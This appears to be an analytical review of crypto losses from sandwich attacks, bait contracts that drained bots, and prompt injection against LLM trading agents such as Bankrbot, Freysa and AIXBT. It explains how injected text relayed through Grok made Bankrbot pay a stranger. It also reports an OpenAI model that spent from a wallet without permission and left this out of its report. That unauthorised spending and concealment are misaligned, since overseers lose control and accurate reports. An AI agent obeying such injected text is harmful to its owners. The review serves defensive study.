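Private orders on Ethereum pass through several companies, some of which reveal them to other traders. An order-flow auction shows a pending trade to bots that bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and gives the user part of the proceeds. The auctions reject bids to sandwich the user, but a bot that has seen an order may be able to attack it outside the auction. Of the sandwiched private orders that Heimbach and colleagues identified, 62.7% appeared in the records of at least one such auction. Bots could therefore have seen these orders in an auction, but the researchers could not prove that the attackers did. They found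 no sign that particular block builders were responsible.

Private orders can also become public by accident. Ethereum occasionally broadcasts a block and then discards it, which exposes any private transactions inside. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,576 further attacks on orders exposed this way. The median attack earned $37 after fees if the order had never appeared in the public queue, but only $0.01 if it had, because more bots competed and fees consumed 76% of the profit instead of 11%.

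On Solana, traders send orders to the next few validators, the computers that take turns producing blocks. Until March 2024, a service run by the company Jito let bots see many of these orders in advance. After it closed, the Solana Foundation and two large staking services withdrew support from validators they suspected of helping attackers. The share of sandwich attacks that occurred in blocks from validators with unusually high numbers of them fell from 50% to 2%. But daily attacks rose to about 46,000 before settling near 20,000. Attackers had started spreading the trades in each attack across separate blocks, and attacks of this kind made up 96% of the total after October 2025.

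Tron keeps a public queue but processes orders by time of arrival. Its founder said this rule blocked about 98% of front-running. The sandwich attacks on Tron are consistent with bots getting their orders to the block producer first, although this cannot be confirmed from the records.

### Why dashboards overstate losses

Many widely quoted totals come from public dashboards that automatically detect sandwich attacks and estimate their profits and losses. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* checked the largest attacks on one dashboard, EigenPhi, over 30 days in early 2026. Three trades made up about 99% of the displayed profits and 78% of the displayed losses, but the attackers earned almost nothing from them. The analysis was posted on the forum of Flashbots, a company that runs one of the order-flow auctions.

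In one case, a user spent $1.44 on an obscure token and the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million. Because the token charged a 90% fee on every trade, the dashboard recorded a large leftover holding for the attacker and priced it at an inflated rate. In a second case, the dashboard valued a worthless token at almost $5 billion a unit because of one tiny trade and reported a profit of $2.36 million, although the two victims together had lost at most $113. In the third, the dashboard missed most of the attacker's sale and reported a profit of $545,000 instead of 19 cents.

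Correcting these three trades reduces the average loss per victim from about $98 to $22. Heimbach and colleagues' method for Ethereum is less vulnerable to this error because they count an attack only if the attacker resells almost everything it bought, which leaves little to misprice.

A commonly quoted estimate of losses to sandwich attacks on Ethereum is about $60 million a year. The dashboard's numbers for the 30 days imply losses of about $6 million, or roughly $74 million a year at the same pace. Excluding the three trades lowers the annual figure to about $16 million. If the $60 million estimate came from similar data, it could therefore consist largely of pricing errors. However, the Flashbots analysis did not check that estimate, and one month of data is not enough to establish how large the errors are over a year.

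Some large losses are real. Gogol and colleagues describe a March 2025 attack in which a trader on Ethereum exchanged 220,000 USDC for another dollar stablecoin and received only about 5,000. The median profit on public Ethereum attacks was about $10, so annual totals depend heavily on rare large attacks, each of which needs checking individually.

### Are AI agents among the victims?

Users of trading bots are certainly victims of sandwich attacks. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, 48 of the 3,126 private victim transactions went to Banana Gun, a trading-bot interface. On Solana, trading apps and bots that take orders through the messaging service Telegram are heavily over-represented among victims. Axiom, a trading app, accounted for 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025. Its share of victims was typically about 19 times its share of trades, or 8 times when Heimbach and colleagues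 counted only attacks with a single victim. These apps handle many new tokens in small pools, which may explain part of the excess.

Axiom had marked 98.5% of its sandwiched users' transactions with a flag meant to prevent front-running. The flag works only for transactions that reach validators through one route, and most of the attacks appear to have used another. An agent that trades through such an app could likewise treat its trades as protected when they are not. But a person usually chooses the trades in these apps, so attacks on their users are not evidence about LLM agents.

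Scripted wallets on Base are closer to the predictable agent in Ye and colleagues' model. In early 2025, three wallets bought a different token about every two minutes, spending a similar amount of ETH each time, and made more than 230 purchases in total. A bot bought shortly before them and sold shortly after, apparently without seeing their orders. The wallets shared funding with the creators of the tokens they bought, which suggests an automated token-launch scheme. One program was exploiting another, but the attacker earned only $206 before fees.

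Two related bots attacked other regular traders on Base in April and May 2026. In one group of 284 victim transactions, every order accepted a minimum of zero tokens, so slippage tolerance gave no protection. The bots also matched unusual fees that some victims paid, so they may have seen the orders in advance. Their 1,448 attacks earned $941 before fees. Predictable trading can therefore be exploited in practice, but these cases were small, and nothing in the records indicates that a language model controlled the victims' wallets.

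No published study appears to have identified LLM agents among the victims of sandwich attacks. Even when a wallet belongs to an agent project, it is hard to tell whether an agent controls the trading. Yu and colleagues examined four projects with public wallet addresses and could not verify for any of them whether software traded autonomously or a person approved the transactions.

Estimates of agents' losses therefore rest on assumptions. Alqithami argues that agents can become a recurring source of profit for attackers because they repeat similar actions at scale, but does not measure this. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, estimates in its blog post *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* (2026) that agents lose more than $50 million a quarter to MEV. The post assumes that agents lose 2–4% of what they trade and does not identify any victims. To lose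 $50 million at those rates, agents would have to trade between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion a quarter, a volume the post does not document. For comparison, all the sandwich bots that Heimbach and colleagues found on Solana together earned an average of about $32 million a quarter before fees. MEV includes more than sandwich attacks, so both figures could be correct, but the $50 million estimate has little support.

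The post also reports that MEV rose by over 40% in pools linked to the agent platform Virtuals while weekly agent transactions grew fivefold. Even if both numbers are right, the victims may not have been agents, because other traders use those pools too.

Researchers could get better evidence from existing records. They could check whether wallets that agent operators have confirmed as their own appear among known sandwich victims, then compare those wallets' losses with those of other traders who placed similar-sized orders in the same pools.

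## Trading bots robbed by bait contracts

Sandwich bots are predictable too, and some people have made money by exploiting them. They set up a trade that passed a bot's profit check, then took the bot's money when it accepted. Published accounts of these cases mention no language model on either side. The cases are still the closest precedents for one AI agent exploiting another, because the victims were programs that chose trades and spent money without human approval.

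### The Jaredfromsubway loss

The best-documented victim is Jaredfromsubway, a bot that has sandwiched Ethereum traders since early 2023 and, by a widely repeated estimate, accounts for about 70% of sandwich attacks on the network. Sandwich bots have pursued smaller and smaller profits as network fees have fallen, according to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jaredfromsubway committed more than $1.14 million to sandwich a trade worth a few dollars. Baiting a bot takes little money when it will commit large sums for tiny gains.

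On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from the bot. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an account by the blockchain security company Blockaid, describes the false market the attacker built to do this. The attacker created tokens that imitated WETH (a token version of ETH with the same value), USDC and USDT (another dollar stablecoin), along with liquidity pools for trading them. The prices in these pools made it look as though the bot could profit by trading through them.

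The accounts differ on what made the tokens convincing. Blockaid emphasises their names, such as "Wrapped Ether". *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, by another security company, CertiK, describes tokens that appeared exchangeable one for one with WETH or USDC. Many legitimate tokens work this way, so the bot had encountered the pattern before.

The bot made money at first. In one early trade it put in about 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603, a gain of roughly $2. To trade, it had to grant token approvals that let the attacker's contracts withdraw its WETH. In the early trades, the contracts took the approved WETH, which used up the approvals. In later, larger trades, they left the WETH untouched, so the approvals stayed open. The bot still recorded a small profit on each trade, but the attacker could now withdraw its money at any time.

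The approvals grew from about 0.007 WETH to about 92 WETH each, and Blockaid counted 423 of them in 42 transactions. Just over a minute after the last approval, the attacker used the open approvals to take 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2.04 million USDT in a single transaction. The bot had already authorised every transfer, so the withdrawal required no new decision from it.

The Block cites a forensic report by Banteg, a pseudonymous developer, that found 16 open approvals of about 92.16 WETH each. Together they match the amount of WETH taken. A cap on the total the bot could leave approved at any one time would have limited the loss.

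Reports also differ on how long the operation took, probably because they measure different parts of it. The Block, citing Blockaid, says the attacker deployed the fake tokens over several weeks. CertiK dates the first bait trade to about a day before the withdrawal, and its block numbers imply that approvals began to stay open less than an hour before it. Protos, citing Banteg, says the luring lasted 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes. On any of these timelines, an operator who reviewed the bot's approvals once a day could have missed the dangerous ones.

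### $7.5 million or $15 million

Some reports gave a loss twice as large, $15 million. That figure came from an X account that used the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward for returning the funds. The Block could not verify that the account was linked to the bot. The account had changed its username eight times and had previously promoted a token and a giveaway, and several observers called it an impersonator. SC Media's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot loses $15 million in exploit* nevertheless presented the figure as fact, along with reward offers of up to $7.5 million and supposed negotiations with a group of "white-hat" hackers.

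The smaller figure has much better support because anyone can add up the transfers on the blockchain. The stolen WETH was worth about $2.6 million and the stablecoins about $4.9 million. The Block notes that no security firm has traced a larger loss, although it was unclear whether the attack had affected other contracts.

A more credible message came from the bot's own blockchain account. It began "Well played" and asked the attacker to return 2,150 ETH, about half of the stolen funds, within 48 hours. The attacker seems to have ignored it. CertiK traced 3,000 ETH to Tornado Cash, a service that makes funds harder to follow, and found that the attacker had exchanged nearly all the rest for another stablecoin. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money, and the attacker's identity is still unknown.

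### What the bot did not check

CertiK blames the bot's handling of approvals. The bot's software assumed that a contract would take the full amount it was approved to take, and did not check afterwards or cancel what was left. Cancelling unused approvals as part of each trade would have prevented the loss, even if the bot had kept trading fake tokens. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum's Jaredfromsubway MEV bot drained after approving its own $7.5M theft* points out that the attacker did not need the bot's private keys or a flaw in a widely used protocol.

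Blockaid instead emphasises that the bot granted approvals to contracts nobody had vetted. It recommends a policy layer that checks every transaction, and sells such a product. Blockaid says its product would have blocked the approvals because the company had already flagged the attacker's contracts as malicious. This would be true only if it flagged them before the bot granted the approvals. Blockaid says it did so before the final withdrawal, but gives no exact times.

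Martin reports in *JaredFromSubway's bot lost $7.5M to fake tokens. We had already flagged them* that a scanner run by Martin's team had marked the bait tokens as fake up to a day before the loss, about when the baiting began. This is also a vendor's claim made after the event. A scanner that flags too many genuine tokens would be of little use to a sandwich bot, which must be ready to trade whatever its victims are buying.

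Blockaid argues that a trading firm with a list of permitted tokens and tight limits on approvals would be harder to bait than a bot that trades anything profitable. But the list has the same drawback, because the firm would miss profitable trades in tokens not on it. If an AI agent's owner wants it to find promising new tokens, a list of established ones would exclude them, so limits on approvals are the more practical protection.

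### Earlier traps for sandwich bots

People were baiting sandwich bots long before 2026. Salmonella, a type of token released in 2021, traded normally for its creator but gave other traders only a fraction of what they were owed. The creator placed an order that looked worth sandwiching, and bots that bought ahead of it could not resell at a profit.

A much larger trap in April 2023 cost the operators of such bots about $25 million. It combined bait with a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use to obtain blocks from block builders. An intermediary called a relay passes the block to the validator whose turn it is. A dishonest validator could profit by rearranging the trades inside, so the relay is supposed to reveal them only after the validator has committed to the block by signing its header, a summary of the block.

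Brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up 16 validators, according to ForkLog. When the network chose one of them to add a block, the brothers offered purchases designed to attract sandwich bots. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the bots belonged to three traders. The bots spent about $25 million on thinly traded tokens to resell at a profit within the same block.

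The brothers' validator then signed a header with only zeros in two important fields. The relay did not check these fields and revealed the block anyway (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*). The brothers replaced their purchases with sales, which gave them the bots' money and left the bots with tokens that almost nobody would buy. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million in USDC for tokens worth $8.25. Flashbots, which created MEV-Boost, fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

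This case is a weaker precedent for bait contracts than the Jaredfromsubway loss. The bait alone would not have taken the bots' money, because the bots relied on the relay to keep their trades in order, and the fix stopped anyone else from using the same method. The attack on Jaredfromsubway needed only contracts that anyone can deploy and a victim that left its approvals open. Other automated traders may have the same weakness without their operators knowing.

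In all three cases, the bot checked whether a trade would be profitable but not who had created the opportunity. Ignoring the creator is reasonable in an ordinary sandwich attack, because the bot's profit doesn't depend on who sent the victim's order. Checking also takes time, and a slower bot may lose the trade to a rival.

An LLM agent that is not racing for a place in the next block has time to look up a token's age, its creator's other contracts and who holds it. But such an agent can be cheaper to bait. The attacker had to pay Jaredfromsubway real profits to keep it trading, while a convincing story may be enough to lure an agent that buys because it expects a price to rise.

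### Whether deceiving a bot is fraud

US prosecutors indicted the Peraire-Bueno brothers in May 2024 on charges including wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first federal prosecution of such a scheme. According to FindLaw, the brothers never denied their actions but disputed that they were illegal. The four-week trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. ForkLog reports that jurors had repeatedly asked for definitions of terms such as "intentional" and "misleading".

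Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. The two sides disagreed about whether the brothers had made one. Prosecutor Danielle Kudla argued that nearly every step was intended to trick the bots, and told the jury that on Ethereum, as elsewhere, "you cannot lie and deceive people for personal gain". The government argued that the purchases were deceptive because the brothers planned to reverse them, and that the invalid signature deceived the relay. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow.

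The defence replied that a proposed transaction is not a promise. Patrick Looby, representing James Peraire-Bueno, told the court that nothing in the bait transactions guaranteed their order in the block. Neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service to break. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether Ethereum's penalty on the brothers for the invalid signature operated like a rule, and Looby called it merely a "disincentive". According to Unchained, the defence had compared the scheme at trial to "stealing a base in baseball".

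Looby also relied on the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who had borrowed millions of dollars in crypto from Mango Markets, an automated lending service, against nearly worthless collateral. A judge acquitted Eisenberg of fraud, partly because the service had no terms that forbade this. Kudla answered that MEV-Boost had written specifications stating that it was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. In her view, the speed of the repair also distinguished the two cases. Prosecutors have appealed the Eisenberg ruling.

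The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, supported the brothers in a brief to the court. It argued that people must have fair notice that an act is a crime, and that prosecutors were trying to enforce an unwritten code of conduct for validators. The brief distinguishes the case from spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they secretly plan to cancel. Some US courts have treated spoofing as fraud, but traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against it, and the brothers had accepted no such rules. The brief also cites Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, who wrote that if "code is law", both the brothers and their alleged victims were playing fairly.

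On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges and closed the case without a retrial. She found that the false header fields could not be material because the relay never checked them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She also found no misrepresentation in the transactions themselves, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

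The ruling does not make it legal to deceive trading bots. Clarke said she was deciding only whether the evidence could support the charges, not whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws. Her reasoning about the header also depends on an unusual fact, since most attackers lie to a program because it will act on the lie. If Jaredfromsubway's software relied on the false token names, as Blockaid suggests, a prosecutor could argue that the names were material. The same argument could apply to a false news story that causes an AI agent to buy. The defence could still point to the lack of rules on Ethereum, but this would not help someone who deceived agents trading shares on a regulated exchange.

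### How often bots take the bait

No one knows how many automated traders fall for bait contracts. Blockaid says it has scanned over 6.3 billion transactions since 2025 and blocked 585 million attacks, about one for every eleven transactions. The attack total covers threats of every kind, and Blockaid does not say how many of the attacks involved bait contracts or how many targeted programs.

Counting bait tokens would not answer the question either. CertiK found that the attacker in the Jaredfromsubway case deployed 131 fake tokens, used 66 in the withdrawal, and held approvals from the bot on 60 of those. A census could count this single operation against one victim as up to 131 traps. A success rate is even harder to calculate because a bot that examines a fake pool and declines to trade leaves no transaction on the blockchain. Researchers would need the bots' internal logs, which operators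 have little reason to share.

The known cases probably overrepresent large losses. An outside analyst noticed the theft from Jaredfromsubway because more than $7 million had left a famous wallet, and the bot's operator has never made a verified public statement. Smaller operators could lose a few thousand dollars without anyone reporting it. Some of the most detailed accounts also come from security companies, which benefit when such attacks seem common and preventable.

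Similar attacks on AI agents may not be profitable. Jaredfromsubway held millions of dollars and behaved consistently enough for an attacker to design a market around its behavior. Most agents probably hold far less, so an attacker would have to recover the cost of building the trap from many small victims. That cost may fall, since the same contracts can bait any trader with the same weakness, and AI systems that find flaws in contracts could help attackers find such weaknesses.

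## Reported losses by language-model agents

Since late 2024, several agents built on language models have sent large sums to strangers who wrote to them. The table lists six reported losses. Only some of these agents were designed to trade, but all could move crypto in response to text.

| Date | Agent | Loss | Route | Attacker | Recovery | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Freysa, the opponent in a public contest | 13.19 ETH (about $47,000) | Persuasion, as the contest intended | Person | None; the money was the prize | Precise figures from a secondary account |
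| March 2025 | Bankrbot, acting for a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok | About $330,000 | "Social engineering", without details | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: one outlet's report |
| 18 March 2025 | AIXBT, a market commentator | About 55.5 ETH ($106,000) | Control panel or manipulated text | Probably a person | None reported | Disputed; no technical report |
| 22 February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde, a token trader | About $250,000 on paper | Probably the agent's own error | None apparent; a person had asked for a gift | None reported | Builder's explanation, with a rival theory |
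| 4 May 2026 | Bankrbot, acting for the Grok wallet | $150,000–200,000 | Injected instruction, relayed by Grok | Person | About 80%, according to the operator | Fairly good: public transfer and operator's account, but deleted posts |
| Later in May 2026 | Bankr, 14 wallets | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Operator promised to reimburse users | Weak: operator's confirmation only |

### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

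Bankr is a crypto trading service whose agent, Bankrbot, takes orders in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that answers users' questions in public replies. Grok therefore had a wallet, although it was not a trading agent. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that no one at xAI administered the wallet.

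On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base blockchain, from Grok's crypto wallet to an X user who had no right to it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the events from public posts and the record of the transfer. The wallet first acquired a Bankr membership token, which expanded its ability to transfer funds. The user then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text instructed Bankrbot to make the payment, and Bankrbot carried it out, treating the reply as an order from the wallet's owner.

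Each program did roughly what its designers intended. Grok decodes text on request, and Bankrbot executes clear orders from accounts that have wallets. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the order came from Grok's account. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a review by the software company Ultra Lab, describes the fault as a confused deputy problem, in which a program that has the authority to act uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Bankrbot could not distinguish Grok's translation of a stranger's words from a decision to pay. CryptoSlate points out that a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a person's confirmation could have stopped the transfer. None of these would have required Bankrbot to identify who originated the payment.

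Bankr tied permissions to the membership token. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the token to Grok's wallet, which activated the full set of transfer tools. Bankr also described the membership as a gift. A stranger could therefore expand what the wallet could do without xAI's agreement. The token did not move any money by itself, and CryptoSlate treats it as one part of the permission system rather than the whole explanation. None of these accounts establishes how much Bankrbot would have sent without the token.

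Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but that the team left this block out when it rewrote the agent. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* instead suggests that the membership token got around a block that was still in place. The founder's explanation is more credible, because the founder has access to the code and is admitting a mistake by the company.

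Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok. It also pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. The switch protects only accounts whose owners turn it on, and the Grok wallet had no administrator to do so.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts the loss at $150,000 but values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. These figures all refer to the same 3 billion tokens and differ only in the price used. The tokens made up about 3% of the total supply, so selling them all at once would probably have brought in less than the quoted price.

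The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted the X account, according to BeInCrypto. 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. If the 80% refers to the value at the time of the transfer, the remaining loss was about $30,000 to $40,000. It could instead refer to the sale proceeds, which might have been much less.

Some reports described the missing 20% as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, the recovery depended on identifying the attacker, which would be much harder with someone who had not used a traceable social media account.

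### Other losses at Bankr

*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* relays a report that an attacker had already taken about $330,000 in three tokens from the same wallet in March 2025, and that Bankrbot then began to block Grok. This fits 0xDeployer's statement that an earlier version had such a block. However, the review found no account of the loss by Bankr, and the original report gives no details of the method beyond "social engineering". If the report is accurate, Bankr later dropped a safeguard that it had introduced in response to a larger theft.

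Later in May 2026, Bankr confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on its platform. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that the company paused transactions and promised to reimburse users in full. The article does not give the total loss or explain how the attacker got in, because Bankr was still investigating.

Bankr told users to abandon the affected addresses, create new recovery phrases (the words that restore a wallet's private key) on clean devices, cancel open spending permissions and scan for malware. These steps would make sense if the attacker had stolen keys or abused those permissions, but they would do little against an agent that still obeyed hostile text. However, a cautious company might give the same advice before it knew the cause. The attack may not have involved the language model at all, so the case cannot count as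 evidence of prompt injection.

### AIXBT and its control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary about crypto markets on X. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the transfer followed two "malicious replies" and came from a wallet the agent used for model portfolios. The agent's maintainer, 0rxbt, blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard its operators use to control it, and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation".

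PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* gives almost the opposite account. It reports that attackers fed the agent misleading messages until it treated the transfers as normal, and that nobody stole credentials or broke into a system. The AIXBT loss is a clear case of an agent losing money to hostile text if this account is right, but mainly a case of poor account security if 0rxbt is right.

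The two accounts may describe different parts of the same event. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* reports that an intruder entered the control panel and queued two prompts ordering the transfer. If so, the agent did obey text, as PointGuard AI says, but the text came through a channel reserved for its operators. An intruder with that much access did not need to deceive the model, and the review notes that the intruder could have taken the money from the control panel in other ways.

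Both sides had a reason to favour their own version. A token linked to AIXBT fell by more than 21% that day, and a break-in might worry its holders less than an agent that anyone could persuade to give away its money. PointGuard AI sells monitoring of agents' behaviour. 0rxbt's version has somewhat better support, because the team had access to its own systems and responded by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and moving its keys. Those measures would help against a break-in but not against a persuasive post. The Block noted that no detailed technical account was available, and PointGuard AI offers no logs that would settle the question.

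### Freysa and the contest to persuade it

In November 2024, Freysa's creators invited people to attack the agent. They gave it a pool of ETH and one rule, never to approve a transfer. Players paid to send it a message, at a price that rose with each attempt, and whoever persuaded it to break the rule would win the pool. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The last attempt succeeded by misrepresenting what the agent's transfer function did, and the player won 13.19 ETH, about $47,000.

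One success in 482 attempts, or about 0.2%, is not a useful estimate of how often persuasion works, because the contest ended with the first success and the players differed in skill and approach. Even a low success rate leaves an agent that answers strangers for free at risk, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

The rule failed because it existed only as an instruction in the agent's prompt. Ordinary code that refused all outgoing transfers would have made the contest impossible to win. Ultra Lab reaches a similar conclusion about all the cases in its review, even though it makes a tool that scans prompts for missing defences. It says the tool would have flagged a gap in three or four of the six cases but would not have prevented any of them outright.

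### The $250,000 gift

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental agent that traded memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly for a joke or story. Its builder, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, launched it on 20 February 2026 with about $50,000 in crypto, a goal of $1 million and an instruction to make no mistakes. Pash said he had focused more on giving the agent desires and autonomy than on restricting it. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help on X.

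SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that two days after the launch, a user claimed his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for treatment. The agent tried to send tokens worth about $300 but sent its entire holding of more than 52 million tokens.

Pash attributed this to a crash that occurred before the agent's software could save the current conversation to long-term memory. After a restart, the agent still had its personality and its notes, but it had lost track of the large number of tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase.

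Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* instead describes a coding error that multiplied the intended 52,439 tokens by 1,000. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* also calls a decimal error plausible. But the agent sent its whole balance, and multiplying an unrelated number by 1,000 would produce that amount only by coincidence. Pash's account explains the amount directly. Both explanations could still be true if the agent misread the scale of its balance.

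The dollar value of the loss is less certain than the number of tokens. The agent put it at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor gives $441,000. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* attributes the higher figure to a rise in the token's price over the following days. The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for only about $40,000, because the market was too small to absorb so many. The agent could not have sold them all for much more at the time, so $40,000 is a better measure of the cash value it gave up.

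Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The story raised interest in the token, and the agent earned a share of the trading fees. SolanaFloor reports that its wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of that weekend, six times what Pash had given it. The agent benefited from the attention, but that does not show that anyone planned the transfer.

Whatever the cause, the case is a poor example of an attack. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, reports that the published explanation ruled out deliberate prompt injection. The user asked for a small gift, probably under false pretences, but apparently could not have known that the agent no longer had its balance in memory. A fixed limit on each transfer would have protected against the agent's error as well as it would against theft.

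### The supposed $45 million breach

Articles about the dangers of AI trading agents also report a much larger loss, usually $40 million or $45 million, but they give different accounts of what happened. *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* (Noda, 2026), a post on the BlockEden.xyz blog, describes an attack on the price data that several agents used. The attackers supposedly distorted prices in small markets, predicted how the agents would react, and took more than $45 million. The post lists a theft of about $40 million from Step Finance, a service for managing crypto portfolios on Solana, as a separate case in which AI agents made the unauthorised transfers. *AI Agents Expose Crypto Wallet Security Gap* (Wang, 2026) instead presents Step Finance as the main incident behind losses of more than $45 million.

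Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it lost about $40 million on 31 January 2026 as "a result of our executive team’s devices being compromised". The company's statement does not mention an agent. Step Finance recovered about $4.7 million. Greig's *Crypto platform Step Finance shutting down after $40 million theft* reports that the company later shut down because of the theft, and gives the same explanation for the theft.

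The blockchain security company Halborn also analysed the theft without mentioning an agent. It concluded that the attackers had probably obtained private keys from the executives' devices or used malware to trick the executives into approving harmful transactions. Halborn estimates the loss at about $30 million. This is close to the $28.9 million that CertiK calculated for the stolen SOL alone, so the company's higher figure may include other tokens.

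Noda gives nearly the same amount of stolen SOL as CertiK but attributes the transfers to agents without citing evidence. Wang mentions the compromised devices, which makes it harder to see why the theft should count as a failure of AI agents. Step Finance made only a brief statement, before its investigation was complete. But access to the executives' devices is enough to explain the theft, and none of these accounts gives a reason to think an agent was involved.

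The separate $45 million attack is harder to check because Noda does not name a victim, an agent, a blockchain or a transaction. A theft of that size from public pools would leave transfers that anyone could add up, as analysts did when the sandwich bot Jaredfromsubway lost a much smaller amount. The post is also inconsistent about who took the money. It first describes an agent that drained $45 million from other services, then attackers who made the agents trade at false prices.

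The $45 million figure may be the sum of other thefts. Noda's list includes a $5 million loss at a service called Makina Finance, which added to the $40 million from Step Finance makes $45 million, but this explanation is only a guess. Without a transaction to examine, the $45 million should not count towards any estimate of what agents have lost.

### Who the attackers were

None of the six cases in the table shows an AI system attacking an agent on its own initiative. People appear to have been responsible in the Freysa, AIXBT and May 2026 Grok cases. Probably no one attacked Lobstar Wilde, and the attacker is unknown in the other two cases. The evidence for a human attacker is strongest in the Grok case because token holders say they identified him. In the other cases, the evidence is mostly activity from social media accounts, which a program could also run. An attacker may also have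 used AI to help write a message, but none of the reports mentions this.

The Grok case is the closest to one agent exploiting another, since one AI system's output caused another to pay. But this was not predation, because Grok did not seek or receive the money. A person used it to pass on an order and kept the proceeds.

There is one documented case of an AI system taking crypto without being told to. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model paid the fees for a software test from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, and nothing suggests that the wallet belonged to a trading agent. The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI, despite having complete logs, discovered it only in an audit three months later.

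### Losses that never become public

The known cases overrepresent agents that operate in public. Freysa ran a public contest, and AIXBT, Lobstar Wilde and Grok all posted on X, where many people could see the loss or read about it soon afterwards. Unusual stories also spread further, so a chatbot that pays a thief after decoding Morse code is more likely to be reported than an agent that accepts a bad price.

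The table contains no sandwich attacks or bait contracts, but agents may still lose money to them, because an owner may mistake either one for an ordinary bad trade. Websites built to make agents pay are also hard to detect from blockchain records, which show the payment but not the page the agent read beforehand. The series therefore cannot show which kind of attack costs agents the most.

Incident databases share this bias because they depend on the same publicity. The AI Incident Database lists only two articles for the Grok case, one from an entertainment news site and one from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from the news, and an AI system wrote the description in its entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. Three entries or articles about one theft may therefore contain no more evidence than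 the first report.

Reviews can also overstate the number of attacks. The six "heists" in Ultra Lab's review include a contest prize, a probable software error and a research demonstration on a test network. The other three were thefts, all from Bankrbot or AIXBT.

Losses in brokerage accounts are even less likely to become public, since outsiders cannot inspect the trades. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading to ordinary customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase. All five make the customer responsible for the risk of investment decisions. SIPC, which protects US brokerage customers, covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not an agent's mistaken trades. A customer whose agent traded on a false story would therefore have little prospect of compensation and little reason to report the loss.

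Robinhood also does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which might reveal that the agent disobeyed. But if the customer told the agent to buy on good news and the news was false, the trade would match the instruction, so the comparison would not show that anything had gone wrong.

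## Hostile text found on websites, in token data and in agent registries

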